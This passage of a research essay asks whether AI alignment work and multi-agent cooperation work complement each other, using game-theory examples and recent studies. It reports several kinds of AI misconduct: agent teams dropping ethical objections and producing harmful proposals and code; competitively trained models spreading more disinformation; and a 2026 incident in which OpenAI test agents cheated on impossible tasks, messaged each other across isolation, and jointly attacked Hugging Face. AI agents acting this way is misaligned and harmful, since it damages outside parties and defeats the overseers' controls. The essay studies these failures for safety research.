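The measures would be harder to use on deployed systems. In a further test with 100 random games for each of several sizes, the measures of alignment were far easier to estimate from limited observations than the measures of capability, out of four measures in total. An observer sees what the agents did but not the better or worse things they might have done. To tell individual from collective capability, the observer also has to watch the same agents act both alone and together.

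### Why the theorem does not settle the question

Proposition 1 shows that the four measures can vary independently, since every combination of their values occurs in some game. This doesn't mean that alignment research and cooperation research are separate jobs. The proof changes individual alignment while holding the other measures fixed by changing what the principals want and leaving the agents alone. Alignment researchers change the agents, which also changes the agent game, its equilibria and how much the agents can gain by cooperating. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) identifies three sources of misalignment: an AI system's objectives, what people can observe about it, and whose interests it serves. It similarly cautions that these can be separated in analysis but affect one another in real deployments.

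The theorem gives only an upper limit on the principals' loss. That limit is a sum, so an increase in collective capability lowers it by the same amount whether alignment is high or low. The actual loss can behave quite differently, as a worked example shows.

### Two farms and one well

Two farmers share a well, and each has an AI system that runs a pump. Their payoffs form another prisoner's dilemma. If both systems pump moderately, each farmer gets 3. If both pump heavily, the well runs low and each gets 1. If only one pumps heavily, its farmer gets 5 and the other gets 0.

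Suppose each system is perfectly aligned with its own farmer. Heavy pumping is better for a farmer whatever the neighbour does, so systems that cannot cooperate both pump heavily and the farmers get 1 each. Systems that can make a binding agreement both pump moderately, and the farmers get 3 each. With perfect alignment, the ability to cooperate therefore raises each farmer's payoff by 2. In this case the theorem's limit equals the actual loss.

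Suppose instead that each system cares about both farmers equally. Its payoff is the farmers' average payoff, which is 3 if both pump moderately, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Each system then does better by pumping moderately, whatever the other does, so the farmers get 3 each without any agreement. Under the distance measure used in the paper's experiments, these systems score only about 0.45 for individual alignment. Making each system loyal only to its own farmer would raise that score to 1 but lower each farmer's payoff from 3 to 1.

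Such systems come closer to value alignment than to intent alignment, so here the thick kind of alignment is better for everyone. This benefit may not last, because a farmer who swaps a fair-minded system for a loyal one gets 5 instead of 3 if the neighbour keeps a fair-minded one. The neighbour then has the same reason to switch, and if both switch, each gets 1 again.

Farmers can also be better off when misaligned systems fail to cooperate. Suppose training rewards each system for the total water that both pumps deliver but penalizes it for wear on its own pump. The systems' payoffs are the mirror image of the farmers' dilemma: each system gets 3 if both pump heavily and 1 if both pump moderately, and if only one pumps heavily, that one gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each system does better by pumping moderately whatever the other does, so both pump moderately and the farmers get 3 each.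 If the systems learn to cooperate, they collude to pump heavily, and the farmers get 1 each.

Here the theorem's limit on the farmers' average loss falls while their actual loss rises. Using the same distance measure, the limit is about 17 before the systems learn to cooperate and about 15 afterwards, while the actual loss goes from 0 to 2. Both limits are far above any loss that could occur. Something similar must happen whenever the agents want exactly the opposite of what their principals want and calibration holds, because the principals then do worse as the agents do better on average.

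### What decides the sign

We can apply the four-outcome model to these cases by using the average payoff of the people involved. With cooperation but no alignment, the cars take different roads but have no reason to prefer one assignment over the other. Their passengers average 3 or 5 depending on which car takes which road, or 4 in expectation if the cars toss a coin. With alignment alone, each car can choose the road that is never worse for its passenger and sometimes better. The first takes the beachfront, the second takes the autobahn, and the passengers average 5.

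| Starting point | Neither | Cooperation only | Alignment only | Both | Cross-effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well, systems that care about both farmers | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Well, systems with the mirror-image dilemma | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +4 |
| Two cars | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | −1.5 |

Alignment and cooperation are complements in the well example and substitutes in the road example. In the well example they cannot be substitutes, whatever the misaligned systems are like. Aligned systems gain the farmers 2 each by cooperating, and no misaligned systems could gain them more, because the farmers' average payoff is always between 1 and 3 and so cannot rise by more than 2.

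The result for the cars is less secure. If the first car takes the autobahn and the second the beachfront, neither passenger would gain if only their own car switched routes, so this is also an equilibrium between aligned cars. The passengers then average 3. The paper's measure of collective capability starts from the worst equilibrium, and doing the same here makes the cross-effect +0.5. The sign of the cross-effect therefore depends on whether aligned cars can be relied on to avoid a route that is never better for their passengers than the alternative.

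In the well example, the farmers' interests clash because each gains by pumping more at the other's expense, and loyal AI systems carry that clash into their own dealings. In the road example, both passengers like the same outcome best, and the cars got in each other's way only because the first one pursued something its passenger did not want. Alignment removes the second kind of conflict but not the first. People who expect AI systems to deal mostly with disputes like the farmers' therefore have reason to see the two lines of research as complements, while people who expect most trouble between AI systems to come from faults in the systems themselves have reason to see them as substitutes.

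## Whether alignment training carries over to groups of AI systems

Analyses of delegation games take each agent's alignment as given and examine what happens when agents interact. But developers mostly train and test models one at a time, and a model may behave differently among other agents. If a well-behaved model always made a well-behaved team, testing the model would in effect test the team, and alignment research would make much multi-agent work redundant. The value of alignment alone (*x*) is lower than single-model tests suggest if good behaviour weakens in groups.

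Two papers from 2026 measure the single-versus-team gap, the difference between how well a model keeps to its safety goals when it works alone and when copies of it work as a team. Both mostly use Anthropic's Claude models. Four researchers worked on both papers, and the later one reuses tasks from the earlier one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than matching results from separate groups would be.

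### Twelve jobs, alone and in a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model working alone with a team of copies of the same model on twelve jobs in which behaving well makes a business goal harder to reach. The copies in each team had different roles and a common goal.

Ten of the jobs were consulting proposals based on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. In one, a bank wants higher profits from consumer loans and notes that it earns most from poorer households and some minority communities, who pay late fees and refinance often. This job was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that paid $335 million to settle discrimination claims. In the team version, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the proposal.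 The lone agent got the same list of roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing, so role-playing is less likely to explain any difference between the two versions.

The other two jobs were to write software. One program was a news recommender, where false articles attract the most readers. The other decides, on a tight budget, which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A manager agent divided the work, and coding agents approved each other's parts.

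AI graders scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and, separately, for ethics. The ethics score measures how closely a proposal follows Claude's constitution, the published principles Anthropic uses in training. It is closer to a measure of value alignment than of intent alignment, because a bank that asks for profit may get what it wanted from an unethical proposal.

With Claude Opus 4.1, lone agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams' proposals, while teams' scored higher on business value. Some of the ethics gap arose because lone agents refused more often, and refusals get nearly full marks for ethics. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. On a request to grow a social media company, for example, lone agents averaged 6.53 and teams 3.41.

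Shen and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them. The instructions were to judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal, and to give no credit for cautious wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave lone agents 0.72 and teams 0.38. The difference was wider among the AI graders, which gave lone agents 0.85 and teams 0.42 on the same proposals. Only one person rated each proposal, so agreement between raters is unknown.

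### Where the objections went

When asked about the bank's loans, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed a plan with transparent terms and financial education. A team of agents proposed finding areas where households earn less than $45,000 and selling those households loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. Some agents in the team had raised ethical concerns, and the team responded in its proposal by planning documents to defend the bank against regulators.

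Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to see how this happened. When a manager split up a job, agents given narrow parts, such as financial projections or web searches, rarely considered ethics. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but the other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. By the time the communications director put the proposal together, most of the objections had been dropped.

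The software teams showed a different fault. In one run, an agent wrote documentation saying that the recommender should minimise misinformation, while another agent wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be false at the top. Of the 50 articles the program recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. This is miscoordination, since no client would want a program that contradicts its documentation. Agents that are better at checking each other's work might avoid it without any change in their values.

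Clumsiness is a less plausible explanation when an agent ignores a colleague's ethical objection. Still, the agents were doing things developers train for, such as sticking to the assigned task and helping whoever asks. These habits do less damage in a lone agent because it sees the whole request.

Shen and colleagues built 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some flat and some hierarchical, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on team structure.

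### What a better model does to the gap

The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The table gives the ethics gap between lone agents and teams on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Job | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommender | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A method that only makes teams behave like lone agents can gain no more than the gap between the two. On the consulting and sepsis tasks, such methods had almost nothing left to gain with the newer model, as expected if the two kinds of research are substitutes. On the recommender task, lone agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, so the gap did not change and the cross-effect was about zero. Opus 4.5 differs from Opus 4.1 in skill as well as in alignment training, so the improvement cannot all be credited to alignment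 research.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had no consistent gap either, but this was because it scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. (GPT-5-mini also had none, though its teams often failed to send emails in the right format.) Aligning a model like GPT-4.1 better might therefore open a gap at first, as lone agents improve faster than teams, and close it later. Alignment and team research would then be complements early on and substitutes later, as in the earlier example where the sign changed with the size of the step.

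### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of the gap and ways to close it. Their basic team had one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the job into eight modules and handed them out. The coders shared files but could not message each other.

In the sepsis task, the team built a program that decides whether to treat or discharge each patient. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test set, where 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis and catching 27 of them costs at least $1,445 per patient on average. The safety score is the share of cases caught. For a recommender like the one above,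 it is the share of the top 50 articles that are not misinformation.

The table shows the gap in percentage points and how much the most successful repair, a safety lead combined with a safety document, improved on the basic team. Each figure is based on roughly 30 runs of each arrangement.

| Model | Sepsis gap | Sepsis gain from repair | Recommender gap | Recommender gain from repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
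| Mythos Preview | 59 | 84 | 3 | 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 29 | 17 | 15 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 36 | 12 | 4 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 11 | 15 | 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 19 | 14 | 12 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on the news recommender. A developer who tested it only on the recommender would have thought it nearly safe to use in teams. Since the repair added 84 points on sepsis, the basic Mythos Preview team can have caught at most about 16% of cases on average. A lone Mythos Preview agent caught at most about 75%.

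The sepsis results also seem at odds with those of Shen and colleagues, who found that Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on a similar task. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are later models, yet their gaps here are about 35 points. The set-ups differ in ways that might matter. For instance, Shen and colleagues had coders approve each other's work. Either way, a small gap in one set-up is poor evidence of a small gap in another.

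### Why one agent had to be in charge

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several obvious remedies. They had agents review each other's modules in three arrangements, with and without instructions to look for safety problems. They also tried telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system, and telling coders to report concerns to the manager. None of these measures reliably made the teams behave as a lone agent does. A group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on the sepsis task, which suggests that more capable models may organise themselves better if they can talk to each other.

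Two measures worked well in combination. The manager appointed one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file. The manager also wrote a document of safety requirements at the start and shared it with everyone. On sepsis, this brought all five models to the level of a lone agent. On the recommender, it brought four of them within a few points of the lone agent but left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short. In consulting teams running on Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead alone beat the lone agent, and adding a document did better still.

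Srinivasan and colleagues favour diffusion of responsibility as the explanation. Psychologists know this effect from studies of bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen it miss sepsis patients, and tried to fix it. Basic Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than lone agents.

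Across the five models, lone agents scored 24 points higher on sepsis than basic teams, but only 4 points higher among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and fixing. The safety lead helped mostly through those same three activities. The document did not make agents test more, and seems instead to have made each coder more cautious within its own module. That would explain why the safety lead and the document worked better together than either did alone.

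This is good evidence but not proof. The researchers randomly assigned teams to a safety lead or a chat, but they only observed whether agents tested and fixed things, so some other difference could explain both the testing and the safety. On the recommender, the same three behaviours account for 2 points of the 12-point gap between lone agents and teams.

### Whether the repair needs an aligned lead

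In all of these teams, the safety lead ran on the same alignment-trained model as the coders. The repair gave that model a view of the whole problem and the power to act on it, but how it acted depended on its training. Srinivasan and colleagues took the lone agent as their target because they regard it as a fully informed, aligned decision-maker. There would be little point in making a team behave like a lone agent that was careless about patients.

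Nobody has tested a safety lead with a different goal. A lead with the goal of cutting costs, for example, could discharge more patients by using its permission to change any file. The closest test is by Shen and colleagues, who instructed some agents in their 90 consultancies to ignore ethics. Even a few such agents lowered a team's ethics score without a proportional gain in business value, but none of them had a safety lead's authority.

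Suppose a lead is useless unless it is aligned. Then solving team problems adds nothing when alignment has failed, so *y* equals *z* and the cross-effect, 1 − *x* − *y* + *z*, reduces to 1 − *x*. Alignment and this kind of team research are therefore complements, and they complement each other more strongly when aligned teams do worse with their team problems unsolved.

Other repairs do not depend on alignment in this way. A hospital could run the finished program on patients whose diagnoses it already knows, and reject it if it misses more than 5% of the sepsis cases. This check works just as well when the agents that wrote the program are careless. It raises *y*, and so makes the two lines of research closer to substitutes. The hospital might also appoint one well-tested model to lead eight less reliable coders, and would then need one aligned model rather than nine. Whether one such lead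 could control eight coders is an open question that matters for funding decisions.

### Agents with rival principals

Each of these teams had one client and one goal, so the client could make one agent the safety lead, with authority over the rest. The baker and the landlord have no common boss who could appoint a lead for both assistants. In a dispute like the farmers', the trouble comes from each agent's loyalty to its own side.

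Experiments on this kind of problem mostly use textbook games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 such games against each other and against fixed strategies. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the farmers' well.

The models behaved similarly in games where players gain by matching each other's choices, but they differed widely in the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round versions. Two players like GPT-5 Nano would end ten rounds with about 10 points each, compared with 30 each if they cooperated every time.

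A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did, and Affonso concludes that training is mainly responsible for the differences. Cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across generations of Google's Flash models.

It is hard to say which of these models is best aligned. Nobody can punish a player who stops cooperating in the final round, so an agent that cares only about its principal should stop then. Gemini 3 Pro did, cooperating more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro was better aligned in the thin sense of serving its principal, and Opus 4.6 in the thick sense of being a good citizen. GPT-5 Nano looks poorly aligned in both senses, because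 refusing to cooperate from the start also loses its principal points against partners who would have cooperated in return.

Other experiments also find no common pattern. In a public goods game, each player can pay into a pot that grows and is then shared equally, so the group does best if everyone pays, but each player does best by holding back. People usually start generously and pay less as the rounds go on. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models paid more at the end than at the beginning and only one paid less. No model's rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was between 20% and 50%, the usual range for people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, become free-riders in public goods games.

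More cooperation is not always better for the people an agent serves. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites an experiment in which models' contributions to a shared pot could stay the same even when the pot returned nothing. An assistant that did this with real money would waste it without benefiting anyone else.

These experiments are quite different from a real negotiation. The games are famous, so the models' training data probably included a lot about them, and the models play for points rather than for a person with something at stake. Affonso found that cooperative models did not ask for less in bargaining games, so the baker may learn little from a model's record in the prisoner's dilemma about how it would haggle over her rent. None of these experiments varied how well aligned a model was while keeping everything else fixed, so they cannot show the sign of the cross-effect.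 They do count against one argument for substitutes, which is that the ordinary training of AI assistants will produce agents that cooperate sensibly with strangers.

### Competition as a trainer

In the cases so far, the models stayed the same while their surroundings changed, but companies also retrain models to win customers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote several versions of a message, twenty simulated readers chose the one they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winners.

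The trained models generally won more often against their untrained versions, but they also misbehaved more. El and Zou tested both models for five kinds of harm, such as misrepresenting a product. They explicitly told the models to be truthful, but harm still rose in nine of the ten cases. In the worst case, the share of Qwen's social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where the share with disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

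The absolute rates are mostly low, and another language model simulated the readers, though people did prefer the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons. Winning and lying are also less closely linked than the paper's title suggests. With one of the two training methods, Qwen's rate of misrepresenting products rose by more than half, from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches, but its sales barely increased.

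The fault in this experiment is familiar from single-agent alignment, even though the experiment could easily be classed as multi-agent risk. The training rewarded what readers liked instead of what was true. Competition explains why a company would train a model this way, since an honest seller whose rivals all use the method may lose customers by refusing it. Better alignment methods could reduce the damage or make it easier to detect, but companies still have to choose to use them, and agreements or rules among competitors would make that choice easier. On this reading the two kinds of work are complements, because alignment methods are worth more where companies don't lose customers by using them.

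### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used transcripts that included the agents' reasoning to reconstruct what the agents did and why. Two of the three work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, a safety research group.

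The misbehavior began with individual agents. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and started looking for ways to cheat before they knew that other agents were there. They came across each other during that search.

The group then changed how the agents behaved. They divided up the work, assigned each other tasks, and achieved things that the investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Some accepted likely failure at their own task so that the others could learn something. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared channel during the attack quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined partly because they expected the results to be useful for cheating and partly from a general inclination to help their peers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes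 one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

Many of the agents on the channel had got there by trying to cheat, so the 90% describes a group already inclined to break rules and doesn't show that peers can corrupt nine out of ten well-behaved agents. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation with the same title, adds that the main model involved was an unreleased one, which the investigators call "highly persistent", and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model on the same impossible task with and without the channel, which would separate the channel's effect from the other causes.

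The cheating seems to have started because individual AI systems were misaligned, and its scale seems to be due to the group, though this reading depends on that comparison being firm.

Either kind of safeguard might then have prevented most of the harm. Agents that stopped when they found their task impossible would not have attacked anyone, even if they could communicate. If the agents were inclined to cheat but could not communicate, they would probably have achieved much less. For this failure, the two lines of work look like substitutes and come close to following the best-shot rule.

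That holds only if aligned agents would have resisted their peers. If a mostly well-behaved agent joins in once hundreds of others are taking part, alignment that holds up in single-agent tests would not have been enough, and controls on communication would keep much of their value even after alignment improves. The investigation could not settle this. It lasted six working days on OpenAI's premises, covered one week of activity, and excluded OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

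### Does alignment compose?

Großmann concludes from studies like these that alignment does not compose, meaning that combining aligned systems does not guarantee an aligned group. Großmann argues that if people need a separate notion of alignment for groups, the guarantee has not carried over from the model to the group. The same problem arises when groups of AI systems deal with people, companies and governments, so alignment has to be established again at each level.

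Großmann supports this with Shen and colleagues' results and several other experiments. In one, agents that each had a default opinion conformed to one another until the population held the opposite view. In another, changing the order in which agents interacted substantially altered the group's decision, although the models and prompts stayed the same. Großmann concedes that these studies define alignment in different ways, and that none shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

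This concession lets a defender of single-agent research argue that the teams failed because their members were only roughly aligned, and that a model that truly cared about sepsis patients would have tested the program even if testing wasn't its job. The results for Opus 4.5 on consulting and sepsis give this argument some support. The recommender results and later models' large gaps on sepsis count against it, at least for the alignment improvements developers have made so far.

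"Does not compose" is also a claim about guarantees. It is true if even one team of aligned agents behaves badly, even if most such teams behave well. A funder needs to know how often and how badly teams fail, and whether better models fail less. The evidence so far comes from a few tasks, nearly all run with Claude models. Most of those tasks force a choice between two goals that cannot both be met, so the gap may be much smaller for teams whose goals do not conflict.

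Großmann also argues that nobody can guarantee the alignment of a single model in open-ended use. Someone who accepts this should put more weight on outcomes where alignment is incomplete. In those outcomes, the value of multi-agent work depends on *y* − *z*, the good it does among imperfect agents. A safety lead that runs on the same imperfect model as its team may do little good there, so outside checks, like the hospital's test on known patients, become the more attractive option.

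## Conflict between aligned AI systems that no principal wanted

Experiments on AI systems with rival principals have used models whose alignment is open to doubt, so it is hard to tell whether the models or the rivalry caused the trouble. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* that even if every agent were fully aligned in the thin sense, they could still start conflicts that none of their principals wanted. They wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that studies how to prevent extreme suffering, and mainly have in mind wars between very powerful AI systems, but much of their reasoning also applies to agents negotiating a lease.

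### Conflict that nobody would have approved

Clifton and colleagues call a conflict unendorsed if it results from decisions that none of the principals would endorse after proper reflection. The test is what the principal would have approved when he deployed the agent, which can differ from what he approves during a dispute. Suppose the landlord asks his assistant every evening whether the baker is bargaining in good faith, and the assistant truthfully reports each delay and sharp remark. After three weeks he is so angry that he agrees to leave the shop empty. He would have rejected that plan on the day he sent the assistant to negotiate, so the conflict is unendorsed even though he agreed to it.

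The definition excludes conflicts that people really want. If the landlord sets out to ruin the baker and an obedient assistant helps him, the fault lies in the landlord's motives, which neither alignment research nor cooperation research tries to change. Clifton and colleagues concede that "an appropriate process of reflection" is vague. The phrase is especially unclear in cases like the farmers' well, where each farmer might endorse heavy pumping as the best response to a neighbour who does the same, and still not want the well to run dry.

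They use a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show which combinations of faults cause an accident, to set out how unendorsed conflict could arise. It requires both that an agent either lacks an ability it needs to reach a deal or has misunderstood its principal's preferences about bargaining, and that consulting the principal fails to prevent the conflict.

A loyal agent can still contribute to such a conflict if it lacks a skill, as Christiano's definition of intent alignment allows, or if it is wrong about what its principal wants. It might misjudge how bad its principal would consider a particular conflict, or how the principal would want it to reason through a difficult bargaining problem, for example whether it should ever make a threat that it cannot take back. AI systems learn much of this from human feedback, and people do not always judge bargaining well. One common bias is the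 fixed-pie error, the assumption that whatever one side gains the other must lose. A trainer who makes this error might reward an assistant for turning down deals that would have benefited both sides.

### Why agents fight when a deal would suit both

Clifton and colleagues give four reasons why rational agents might fight even when both would prefer a deal: private information, inability to commit, miscoordination, and preferences for conflict itself, such as spite. A spiteful agent is misaligned unless its principal is also spiteful, so making agents perfectly faithful to their principals would remove most of the fourth cause but not the other three.

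The lease shows how private information can prevent a deal. The landlord would accept $2,000 a month. Suppose his assistant thinks the baker's limit is equally likely to be $2,200 or $2,600, and it can make only one final offer. An offer of $2,200 is sure to succeed and gains the landlord $200. An offer of $2,600 has a 50% chance of gaining him $600, for an average of $300. A faithful assistant therefore asks for $2,600, and half the time the shop ends up empty. The baker's assistant could announce that her limit is $2,200, but an assistant whose principal could pay $2,600 would have reason to say the same.

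Two sides that know all the facts can still fight if they cannot commit to an agreement. Suppose two AI systems dispute a lasting water right worth 100 units, and each would lose 10 units in a fight, whoever wins. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 from fighting. Next year the first system will be stronger and would win nine times out of ten. It offers a permanent even split, worth 50 to each side. But next year the second system would expect nothing from a fight, so the first would serve its principal best by demanding nearly everything. If the first system cannot commit now to keeping the even split, the second does better to fight at once. The first system's loyalty contributes to the conflict, because a loyal agent breaks a promise when its principal gains by it, unless the principal wants promises kept.

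Political scientists use this kind of model to explain wars between states. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to people and AI, and argues that both problems are especially likely in that case, partly because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret how they work. AI systems that can judge each other only from the outside would have the same difficulty. But AI systems might be much better than people at assessing each other, which would weaken the parallel with states.

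### A hard or a moderate demand

Two agents can miscoordinate even when neither has private information about the stakes and the balance of power is stable. Suppose they must divide 100 units, and each makes either a moderate or a hard demand without seeing the other's. Each agent wants exactly what its principal wants, so its payoffs are also its principal's.

| First agent | Second agent | First principal gets | Second principal gets |
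|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 50 | 50 |
| Hard | Moderate | 70 | 30 |
| Moderate | Hard | 30 | 70 |
| Hard | Hard | 20 | 20 |

Let *q* be the probability an agent assigns to the other making a hard demand. A hard demand then yields 20*q* + 70(1 − *q*) = 70 − 50*q* on average, and a moderate one yields 30*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 − 20*q*. The hard demand is better whenever *q* is below two thirds. If each agent thinks the other is equally likely to make either demand, each expects 45 from a hard demand and 40 from a moderate one. Both therefore make hard demands, and their principals get 20 each instead of the 50 each they would get if both demands were moderate.

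Each agent wrongly thought the other had an even chance of being moderate, but more accurate beliefs help only partly. If both agents follow the same strategy and each correctly predicts the other's, the only equilibrium is for each to be hard two thirds of the time. Both are then hard in four cases out of nine, and each principal averages about 36.7.

The game also shows the harm in misreading a principal. If a deadlock would ruin the first principal, the last row might be worth −20 to her instead of 20. A hard demand is then better only if *q* is below two sevenths. At *q* = 0.5, it is worth 25 to her on average, while a moderate demand is worth 40. An agent that assumes the usual payoff of 20 will still make the hard demand, believing that it is doing what she wants.

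### The race to commit first

In the farmers' dilemma, heavy pumping was best whatever the neighbour did, but here the best reply to a hard demand is a moderate one, which brings 30 instead of 20. An agent therefore gets 70 if it can prove it is locked into a hard demand before the other agent has committed to anything. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this gives agents a motive to commit as early as possible, before they have thought enough about what to commit to. If two agents do this without knowing of each other's commitments, the result can be disastrous for both, as when two drivers in a game of Chicken both throw out their steering wheels.

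Whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it knows about the other when it commits, not necessarily on which agent commits earlier. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment while still free to choose will adapt to it if it cares only about the consequences from then on. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they threaten whenever a threat is likely to work, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats.

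A faithful agent need not be like this. Many people would rather lose money than give in to a bully, and an agent that serves them well would share that attitude. But two agents that refuse to be bullied can disagree about what bullying is. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different definitions of fairness from bargaining theory.

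For example, suppose a well yields 100 units of water, the first farm can use all of it, the second can use at most 50, and neither gets any without an agreement. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two farms' gains, which gives each farm 50 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each farm the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 66.7 units for the first and 33.3 for the second. If the first farm's system commits to the Kalai-Smorodinsky split and the second farm's system commits to the Nash split, they demand a total of 116.7 units. Each system then treats the other's demand as unfair and is committed to retaliating.

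*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) replies that agents don't have to hurry, because an agent can settle on its own commitment before it looks at anyone else's, and proposes punishment in proportion to the offence. (ASI, artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people.) Under this proposal, each side decides how much to demand and leaves the rest. If the demands overlap, each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond what was left for it, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both sides demand 51 units out of 100, each ends up with 47, a modest loss.

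Under this rule the two sides together always lose three times the overlap. With an overlap of 16.7 units, the two farms would lose half of the water and end up with 33.3 and 16.7. That is far better than all-out war, but a well-designed punishment does not make up for different ideas of fairness. The author expects the demands of superintelligent agents to match closely. Days after publishing the post, the author found a possibly fatal flaw in it. An agent may gain by making an exception for opponents who bound themselves before they knew of the exception, since it loses less by giving in to them than by fighting. If agents make that exception, blind commitment becomes advantageous again.

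Threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that they may not be as rare among AI systems, because an AI system could bind itself by changing its code, others could more easily verify the change, and some AI systems may be too powerful for their victims to punish. He concedes that an agent foolish enough to be rushed into a bad commitment might be too foolish to do much damage, though he would not count on it. He does not expect disaster by default and is not certain that the problem is a big one, but he thinks the stakes justify more work on it.

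### Whether capable agents would find a way out

The most natural objection to the first half of the fault tree is that agents clever enough to fight a catastrophic war would be clever enough to avoid one. Clifton and colleagues credit the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" to Allan Dafoe, a founder of Cooperative AI. The hypothesis is that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI.

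Unlike people, AI systems could prove what they will do by letting each other inspect their code. Di Giovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extended earlier work on this idea to cases with private information. In their model, an agent can commit to revealing what it knows only if the other agent would do the same and would then cooperate. They show that an efficient outcome is then always possible in equilibrium. In the lease example, the two assistants could reveal their limits to each other under such a rule and settle on a rent in between.

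Agents may fail to reach a good equilibrium even when one exists, as the demand game shows. Suppose agents can adopt a verifiable rule, "be moderate towards anyone who has adopted this rule, and otherwise do what I would have done anyway". If both adopt it, both get 50. An agent that refuses and makes a hard demand expects 70 − 50*q*, where *q* is now the chance that the other would have been hard without the rule. At *q* = 0.5 that comes to 45, so the agent adopts the rule. If *q* is below 0.4, it comes to more than 50, so an agent that expects its rival to be soft refuses. If both agents expect this, both make hard demands and get 20 each.

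Clifton and colleagues give two further reasons for doubt. First, when several powerful AI systems emerge at about the same time, competition may make it risky to introduce the tools that would help them cooperate. For example, an agent that shows its code to a rival may reveal weaknesses to attack, and the rival has no guarantee that the agent is running that code. Second, basic limits on computation make it hard for a program to predict another program as complex as itself. These reasons are more persuasive for the early period, when powerful systems are new to dealing with one another, than for the long run.

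There is very little evidence on how real models reason about such problems. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk want to find cases in which models endorse commitments that would rule out a "safe Pareto improvement", a change to how agents bargain that leaves them all better off whatever their original strategies were. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a method and next steps. Even clear failures by today's models would be only weak evidence about future ones, which may reason about bargaining far better.

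Clifton and colleagues describe their work as a map of what is logically possible. They expect the real disagreements to be about numbers, such as how likely each kind of conflict is and how much a specific intervention would help. Their argument makes it plausible that *x* is below 1 but does not establish how far below.

### Asking the principal first

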